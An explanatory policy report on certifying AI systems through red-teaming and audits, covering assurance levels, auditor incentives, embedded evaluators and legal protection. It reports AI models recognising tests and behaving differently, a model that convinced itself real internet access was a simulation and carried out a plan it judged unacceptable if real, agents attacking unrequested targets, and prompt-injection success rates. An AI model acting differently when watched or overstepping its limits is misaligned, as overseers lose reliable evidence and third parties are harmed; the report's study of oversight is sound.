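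Publishing the toolkit could also make it less useful as a test, as happens with published test questions, though FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. A certifier could spend part of its budget on a fixed set of attacks, so that products can be compared, and part on an open-ended search by skilled people. Only the fixed set would have a passing score. The certificate would record the hours spent on the search and the testers' qualifications and access. The company would have to fix any serious fault the search found before receiving the certificate.

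A certificate must name the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without added safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A certificate for "Claude Opus 4.6" based on the coding test would mislead a company that wanted the model to operate its staff's desktops.

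### What existing schemes certify

ISO/IEC 42001 avoids the repeatability problem because it covers the management system, not the product. An auditor can check whether Tarnwick has a red-teaming procedure, whether named people are responsible for it and, from the records, whether they followed it. A second auditor should reach much the same conclusion.

AIUC-1 is more specific to the product because it covers a particular AI agent in use. It is a private standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for AI agents. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes how a company gets the certificate, usually in four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. It then attacks the agent in realistic scenarios, and finally an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sigman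 works for Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC accredited, and presents AIUC-1 as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements, which include adversarial testing at least every quarter. Outside experts must also check every quarter for harmful replies, answers outside the agent's intended scope, invented facts and unauthorised tool use. The company should rate the faults, assign someone to fix each one and track the repairs.

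The adversarial testing requirement specifies a programme of testing and repair, which an auditor can check consistently. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks and leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable. AIUC distinguishes certification from assurance that the controls on a particular deployment work, and adds that neither guarantees safety.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to read the scope of an AIUC-1 certificate closely. Zeltser says the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser suggests asking for the latest quarterly test results. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The conflicts of interest this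 creates are part of the wider question of who pays for certification.

A Swiss project tried to build a more detailed scheme for AI systems of all kinds. Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe it in *AI Assessment in Practice*. Researchers and the certification company CertX drew on 38 laws, standards and guides to set 139 objectives, with 260 ways of showing that a system meets them. They also identified 95 technical methods for measuring properties such as robustness. The applicant first assesses how risky its system is, and the certifier checks that assessment.

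Of the 139 objectives, 62 concern human oversight, 36 reliability and 29 transparency. Only five concern security and two safety. The counts are a rough guide, since a single security objective could require months of testing and the reliability objectives may cover some resistance to attack. Still, they suggest that objectives about oversight and documentation are easier to write than objectives about attacks.

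Many of the objectives also leave the applicant to set the standard. In one example, the applicant chooses measures of performance, states the results it expects and justifies its choice. Two companies could satisfy that objective with very different levels of performance. This lets the criteria fit any product, but buyers cannot compare certificates without seeing the measures each applicant chose.

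### Assurance levels

Certificates based on red-teaming also differ in how much the auditor could see. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusions. It depends on how much access the auditor has and how much the auditor takes on trust. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with very high confidence that its safeguards are poor.

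| Level | The auditor's access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Achievable, with early pilots done | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months or longer; some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test records; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
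| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, training data, staff and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on computing hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Almost nothing, apart from the absence of wholly new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

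Only level 1 was achievable when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They thought level 2 could follow within months if companies and auditors found ways to protect trade secrets and agreed on common methods. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their dates for levels 3 and 4 were uncertain and assumed heavy investment, so a certificate offered today at either level would need unusually strong evidence.

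At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but a more skilled tester might have found such evidence. The auditor would also miss differences between the company's documents and what its staff do. Some other industries would not call such a brief examination an audit.

Level 2 partly solves the problem of repeatability. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It can also remove every safeguard and attack the underlying model. Finally, it can look for signs that the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The auditor may still miss a secret training run or a fault in a system it didn't sample.

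Levels 3 and 4 mainly deal with dishonest companies. At level 4, auditors would attack the monitoring equipment itself, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. These levels help less when a developer is honest but mistaken. Even a level 3 audit can miss weaknesses that the whole industry shares and nobody has discovered yet. Tarnwick could open every record to its auditors, and its assistant could still fail against next year's attacks.

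### When the model changes

Suppose Tarnwick updates its chat assistant every week and a certifier tests it every quarter. About a dozen new versions will reach users between tests. The 3,000 clean trials bound the failure rate only for the version tested. An update meant to make the assistant more helpful could also make it easier to attack, even if nobody at Tarnwick changed its safeguards.

Changes outside the model can have the same effect. AIUC wants financial firms to reassess an AI system after any material change, meaning one that could reasonably alter its risks, weaken a control or undermine an earlier conclusion. Its list includes new instructions, data sources, tools and spending limits, as well as expansion to new countries or customers. Changes in the threats a system faces also count, so an assistant may need another assessment after someone invents a new kind of attack, even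 if its developer has changed nothing.

One remedy is to write expiry conditions into the certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate should list the model version, safety settings and release method it depends on, and state which changes require another evaluation. If a listed condition no longer holds, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. A fixed end date also helps, because attackers keep improving even when the product hasn't changed.

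It is hard to decide how large a change must be to trigger a review. Financial auditors use accepted thresholds for what counts as material, but AI auditors don't have any yet. If the threshold is too low, every repair suspends the certificate, and Tarnwick has a reason to leave a known fault in place until the next scheduled test. If it is too high, small changes can add up without triggering a review. For example, if each update is allowed to raise attack success by one percentage point, twenty updates could raise it by 20 points. Certifiers can prevent this by comparing each version with the one they originally tested, rather than with the previous one.

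CDEI found the same tension in other industries, where certification has to be strict enough to prevent unjustified certificates and flexible enough to cope with change. For urgent repairs, a certifier could let Tarnwick release the new version immediately, mark the certificate as under review and set a short deadline for retesting. This would remove most of the reason to delay a repair, though a company in the middle of a sale might still delay to avoid the mark.

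Under event-triggered review, a major release or a serious incident leads to a new examination, regardless of schedule. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This is practical when Tarnwick gives its assistant access to a calendar, because testers can concentrate on what the assistant might do with it. It is much harder when Tarnwick retrains the model, because training can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the purpose of the training. After retraining, the certifier should at least rerun the full set of fixed attacks and spend some new hours on open-ended search.

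Monitoring covers the time between reviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year, and using automated checks for behaviour that can change from day to day. These checks can record a change in the model's settings or alert the auditor when the model's responses drift.

Monitoring real use also fixes one weakness of the 3/n rule, because the sample comes from what people actually ask. If Tarnwick's assistant fails in 0.1 percent of uses, a random sample of 3,000 conversations from one day will contain three failures on average. If it fails in 0.01 percent, the same size of sample has only about a one in four chance of containing any, although users would still meet 1,000 failures a day. Random samples will rarely catch a lone attacker, and reviewers can count only the failures they recognise. Reading customers'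 conversations also raises privacy problems, so Tarnwick would first need their permission or a way to remove personal details.

Buyers benefit from these remedies only if they can see the certificate's current status. A certificate printed in a brochure would still look valid after the certifier suspended it. A public online register could show the certified version, the date of the last test and any review under way. Tarnwick could display the same information inside the chat assistant and update it with each release.

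## Who should certify, who should pay, and what legal protection should a certificate give?

A public register would show Tarnwick's customers whether its certificate is current, but not whether the certifier was lenient. Tarnwick chooses the certifier, pays its fee and can hire another firm next year. Suppose the certifier earns $50,000 a year in profit from the contract and expects to keep it for five years. If it reports a serious fault and Tarnwick leaves, the certifier loses $250,000 in expected profit. It can avoid this without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope or calling a serious fault minor.

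A second conflict arises when a firm examines its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns buyers about evaluators that helped design the controls they later review. AIUC comes close to this by testing safeguards it has helped improve, although an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditing firms. Still, the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence, so a developer can meet that commitment with a friendly evaluator.

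### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. For most of the factories studied, a private firm visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a full audit cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

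*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator. Of the 473 factories, 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors, while the other 233 had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the assigned auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks.

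The researchers also ordered back-checks at some of the 240 factories under the old system, which showed that its audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. They reported nearly three quarters of factories as just below the limit, but only 19 percent were. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audits falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

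The new system reduced these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. In response, factories cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly by reducing water pollution at the dirtiest sites. Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28 percent in a later summary, and report that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

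### What carries over to AI

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. But AI certifiers face the same conflict of interest, and Gujarat's experience is a good reason to doubt that professional rules and the threat of losing a licence are enough to overcome it.

Back-checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. In a pollution audit, a second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney, and a large difference suggests that the first reading was false. A difference between two red teams is much weaker evidence of a false report, because their findings vary even when both are honest. A regulator could still back-check the repeatable parts of an AI audit by rerunning the fixed attacks and confirming which version the auditor examined. To check the open-ended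 search, it could secretly plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman, who uses economic theory to recommend a similar trick. However, planted faults would only show how well auditors find kinds of fault the regulator already knows about.

Penalties must also be larger when back-checks are imperfect. Tarnwick's certifier gains $250,000 by hiding a serious fault. If the regulator back-checks one audit in five and always notices the omission, the penalty must exceed $1.25 million to make this unprofitable. If the second team notices only half of such omissions, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million, which could bankrupt a small firm. If Tarnwick could not choose its certifier, the certifier would no longer gain the $250,000.

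Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. Few organisations can test frontier models, and one that knows biology well may be poor at judging cyberattacks. A regulator could draw at random within each speciality, but some draws would have only two or three candidates. The flat fee also discourages long testing, because an auditor who has found nothing after a month of red-teaming earns more by stopping than by continuing. A fee for a fixed number of testing hours would suit AI better.

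Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned by closing a factory or cutting off its water and electricity. In the year before the experiment, it cut off services to almost 10 percent of factories. More honest audits of AI developers would probably have less effect if no authority could act on them.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of automated tools used to make hiring or promotion decisions. Employers must have the tools audited every year for race and gender bias and must publish the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law does not forbid them to use a tool with a lower ratio.

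For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6 percent) and the notices that the law requires with job advertisements from 13 (3.3 percent). Employers without them did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An applicant who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

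DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, studied the same law through the people who had to apply it. They found that people disagreed over who counted as a legitimate auditor, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

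In Gujarat, every factory in the experiment had to submit an audit, so reformers could concentrate on making auditors report honestly. In New York, an employer could often avoid an audit by deciding that the law did not apply. Assigning auditors at random would not have fixed that. A law for AI developers should therefore define which companies it covers by criteria that outsiders can check, such as revenue or training computation, or require companies that claim an exemption to register the claim.

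### Private regulators, supervised auditors and government testers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to check AI, and could pay AI experts' market salaries. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

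This could work well for frequent, visible harms. If one regulator's clients have twice as many accidents as another's, the government can see the difference within a year or so. It would work poorly for rare catastrophes, because a lenient regulator and a strict one could both have perfect records until the first disaster. Until then, developers would have a reason to choose the lenient one.

A supervisor of auditors would judge how auditors work instead of waiting for accidents. The United States created one for financial auditing in 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The audited companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress did not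 adopt the requirement.

Two proposals for AI come closer to the Gujarat reform than supervision alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, which The Decoder describes as a way to prevent "evaluator shopping", where developers look for the most lenient auditor. Neither proposal guarantees that anyone repeats the evaluators' work.

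Government testers such as AISI have no clients to lose, and they can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But a government may want its national AI companies to succeed, or may depend on their products. Testers also need the power to compel access and to act on bad results. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for legal powers to block or deter dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to protect its own position. Even with such powers, occasional testing is limited because an independent evaluation provides what AISI calls a "snapshot" of a system.

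Insurers could also demand checks, because they lose money when a product they insure causes harm. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would create a profession of independent verifiers whose work would allow an insurance market to develop. AIUC already acts as both insurer and certifier. Its insurance business gives it a reason to certify carefully, but it also earns money by issuing more certificates. Insurers also normally limit what they will pay, so if a policy pays at most $10 million, a disaster that causes $10 billion of harm costs the insurer no more than one that causes $10 million.

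| Design | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certification | The developer | The developer | The certifier can lose a client by being strict |
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Leniency towards rare risks may go unnoticed |
| Supervised auditors | The developer | The developer | The supervisor may discover bad audits too late |
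| Central assignment and funding | A central body | A central pool | Few evaluators have the necessary skills |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Political pressure, and often no power to act |
| Embedded evaluators | So far, the developer | Varies; some take no payment | The developer controls access and can redact evidence |

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and chose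 its own evaluators.

The main argument for this design is that testing a finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. Its example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the version outsiders would normally test. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it now works as an embedded evaluator, but that does not weaken its point about timing.

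Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the access had begun for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

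METR may publish its findings. Anthropic can remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, put these terms to two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

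Chiodo and Edwards both also worried that auditors would become friends with the staff they audit. Chiodo described auditors who get a desk and a badge, join the staff for drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise them. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo insisted that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none, and auditors can't question staff closely for months without getting to know them. One remedy would be to rotate the auditors and have colleagues who never work in the building review their conclusions, though this wouldn't address redaction.

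In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how the redaction terms could work in practice. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and around fifteen interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

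METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the critics were right that redaction would affect the central evidence. Anthropic said that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is more than they would learn from an ordinary certificate.

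The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out stricter terms. It would allow companies to redact material to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, but only through a time-limited process. Anthropic could probably justify many of its redactions as protecting intellectual property. The letter also asks for several evaluation organisations in each company, direct access to the board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unfavourable report. Even an evaluator that takes no fee can be harmed by giving an unfavourable report, because it may lose access to the company. METR, for example, could lose its access to Anthropic, which is valuable to its work and reputation.

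In November, OpenAI signed agreements giving narrower access to Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff but weakens the interviews that Chiodo considers essential. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the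 company it evaluates has a conflict of interest even if it charges nothing.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the law professor Evelyn Aswad asks whether Anthropic's voluntary approach will create meaningful oversight. Just Security, which published the article in October, summarised it as concluding that more must be done to make evaluation effective and transparent. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation should cover both auditing and embedded evaluators. A law could stop companies from ending an evaluator's access after a bad report. It could also give a regulator the unredacted evidence and let the regulator, rather than the developer, make the final decision on whether each redaction was justified.

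### Protection from lawsuits

Some proposals would protect certified developers in court. Suppose Tarnwick's chat assistant gives advice that injures a user, who then sues. In an ordinary negligence case, the user must show that Tarnwick failed to take reasonable care. A certificate could count as evidence of care. A stronger rule, called a rebuttable presumption, would make the court presume that Tarnwick took reasonable care unless the user proved otherwise. The strongest rule, a full safe harbour, would let the certificate defeat the claim.

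Legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, which is expensive and produces records that opponents can use in court. It also makes the law more predictable. After an accident, a jury may think a precaution was obvious even if few experts had suggested it beforehand. Lawsuits already do little to deter the worst disasters, since few companies could pay for the harm. If protection persuaded a developer to accept a demanding audit, the public could be safer.

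Legal protection may lead developers to stop taking precautions that the certificate does not require. Suppose a safeguard would cost Tarnwick $3 million and reduce the compensation it expects to pay from $10 million to $4 million. Without legal protection, the safeguard saves $6 million, which is more than it costs. Under a full safe harbour, Tarnwick pays no compensation either way, so it saves $3 million by leaving the safeguard out. Under a rebuttable presumption, the result depends on how often injured users can still win. If half of those who would otherwise have won still do, the safeguard saves exactly what it costs. If only a quarter do, it saves $1.5 million, and Tarnwick has no financial reason to buy it.

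This problem disappears if the certifier requires the safeguard. Legal protection therefore does least harm where the certificate's criteria are nearly complete, as they may be for a simple product with a long history. Criteria for AI leave out many faults that nobody has discovered yet, and fear of lawsuits is one of the few reasons developers have to look for them.

Legal protection also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to the company seeking a certificate. If a strict certifier requires the $3 million safeguard and a lenient one does not, the strict certifier would have to charge $3 million less to compete, which is more than most audits cost. Companies could then buy immunity from the most lenient certifier, and injured users, who had no say in the choice, would bear the loss. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI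 companies than people".

The United States already offers legal protection for certified technology in one field, anti-terrorism. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, sellers can limit their liability to an amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security sets. If a product passes a further review, courts presume that the seller has a defence, which claimants can defeat only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department. The protection is very strong, but sellers cannot shop for an easier certifier because the department reviews the products itself.

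California's SB 813 started from a similar bargain, but with private certifiers. State Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 drafts would have let the attorney general designate those certifiers to assess AI systems, and given certified developers protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The law California enacted in 2026 concentrates on standards for the certifiers. This is a better place to begin, because a court cannot sensibly decide how much weight a certificate deserves until it knows what the certifier had to check.

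If legislators later return to legal protection, they could limit it to the harms and the product version that the certifier examined. Tarnwick would lose the protection if it hid a known fault or made a major change without a new review. Legislators could also make certifiers pay part of the compensation when a careless audit contributes to an injury, although many certifiers would need insurance to afford it. Even limited protection would be risky while developers choose their own certifiers. Auditors in Gujarat were paid about 24,000 rupees per factory and passed factories that broke the law, and a certificate that protected an AI developer from lawsuits could be worth millions of dollars.

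## Do compliance rules help or hinder the search for faults?

A law can require a developer to look for faults whether or not anyone certifies its product. It can also show the developer the minimum search needed to comply. Professional AI testers have described both effects.

### Testing under a deadline

Suppose Tarnwick plans to launch a new version of its chat assistant on 1 March and reserves the last two weeks of February for red-teaming. If the engineers finish ten days late, the manager can postpone the launch or cut the red-teaming to four days. Everyone at Tarnwick would notice the sales lost through a delay, but not the faults that a shorter test missed. A legal duty to test for the full two weeks would protect the red-teaming, because cutting it short would then have visible consequences too.

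For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI, or work closely with those who do, to learn how organisations treat their testers. Participants included company employees, contractors and university researchers. Ren and colleagues asked about daily work, methods and relations with other departments, then sorted the answers into recurring themes. They found some participants through other participants, and more than half had under a year's experience, so the study is better evidence of how pressure on testers works than of how common it is.

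Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described it as coming just before release. Ren and colleagues call this late red-teaming "the last pass". Fixing a serious fault at that stage means reopening finished work. One tester's team found it could interrupt the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and managers ordered the team to stop its attacks. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defending engineers should win, to avoid trouble later. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

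An outside requirement can strengthen the testers' position. One participant tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. The app's early results fell short of Apple's requirements for release on the App Store, which put the team under pressure. These requirements are private rules, but they had the effect that supporters of legal duties want, since managers couldn't launch the app simply by overruling the testers.

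Companies sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April 2026 the company froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them as faulty. But Anthropic chose when to pause and what to check, and it later acknowledged that its security work that spring had overlooked its evaluations.

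### Testing to the minimum

Ren and colleagues also found companies doing the least that an authority would accept. One participant, an expert in crisis management, helped test a chatbot developed by a government. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. At a social media company, four testers each watched for a different set of keywords in AI-generated comments. When they met to coordinate, they discussed only those keywords.

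Any tester can apply a keyword list, two testers will mostly agree on the result, and a manager can't easily drop it. But it covers only faults that somebody has already reduced to a word. If Tarnwick's chat assistant recommended mixing two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, the reply could pass, because each product's name is harmless by itself.

How the authority enforces the minimum also matters. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, because violations were common and regulators would go after only the worst offender. If a regulator punishes only the worst of ten companies, each needs to be just slightly better than one competitor, and all ten can get worse together without increasing their risk of punishment. Random inspections against a fixed standard would remove this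 incentive, although companies would still have little reason to exceed the standard.

These interviews come from one country, where much of the regulation concerns forbidden content. They are weaker evidence about laws such as the EU's, which require developers of the most capable models to search for large-scale dangers without giving them a list of words to check for.

Testing can also be narrow when no regulator is involved. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, yet 19 of the 22 tested single exchanges, judging one reply to one prompt, although harm can also build up over a long conversation. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that red-teaming favours risks that are easy to measure, match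 legal requirements or have caused public controversy. Their interviews suggest that ease of measurement can narrow testing by itself. Some new work also came from the law, as one participant was assessing models against the EU's AI Act.

Legislators can limit the damage by requiring an open-ended search for faults alongside any fixed list, as the EU code does, and by specifying when that search must start. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development. If Tarnwick's testers had to report before the company settled the design, the company would respond to a serious finding by changing its plan rather than delaying a launch.

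### The "security theater" critique

Early critics doubted that red-teaming belonged in the law. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared public examples of the practice and found that they differed in their purpose, the testers' access and what happened to the findings. It concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

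Some of this has changed. The EU now requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, some outside testers publish the budget used for an attack, and a few work inside the companies. But developers still have no common method, which was a central point of the critique.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, object more fundamentally that companies use alignment training and red-teaming to make their safety claims acceptable even though neither can guarantee safety. They compare language models to ordinary software, in which every yes-or-no decision can double the number of routes through a program. Forty such decisions can give about a trillion routes, so testers can try only a small share and must guess about the rest. Their argument is a weak reason to stop requiring tests, however, because a fault that testers find is real even if they miss others.

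### Gaming a known test

A company that knows exactly how an authority will test its product can prepare for the test instead of improving the product. For example, a developer could pass the keyword test by adding a filter that blocks the listed words, without changing the model.

Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a known sequence of speeds. Software in the car detected this test from signals such as speed, running time, air pressure and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls fully. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted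 the deception in 2015 and said about eleven million cars worldwide had the software. The EU later added a road test to its approval procedure.

An AI model can also detect a test and behave differently in it, which will mislead a regulator who sees only the test result. As a similar remedy, someone independent should measure the product in ordinary use, under conditions the maker can't predict.

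The comparison fails on intent because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to deceive, whereas an AI model may learn during training to behave well when it seems to be under test, even if nobody at the company wanted this or knows about it. Investigators could also look for the instructions in Volkswagen's software. A law against deliberate cheating would not cover an AI company that did not intend the behavior, so the law would also need to require checks for evaluation awareness. Regulators could compare a car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road, but nobody has a similarly clear measure of an AI model's harmfulness.

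AI models can also mistake real life for a test and behave worse as a result, whereas Volkswagen's cars behaved better when they detected a test. In one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model Mythos 5 had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access. The model considered whether the internet was real and noted that, if so, its plan would be unacceptable. It then convinced itself that the setting was staged, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and went ahead.

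### Testers without an invitation

The researchers in West Virginia needed only cars and instruments, but someone who wants to test a commercial AI model usually needs an account, which the developer can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the risk of losing an account and the threat of legal action deter outside testers.

Developers' terms of service forbid users to seek harmful replies or get around safeguards, but a red-teamer has to do both. The developer can then suspend the account, often without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, and the suspension may also end the researcher's other work with the model. The developer might even sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Copyright law may also allow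 a claim against people who bypass technical protections.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected work, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. Other researchers chose safer topics, shared findings only with close contacts or tested downloadable models. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, and it may understate the problem because it leaves out people who never started such research.

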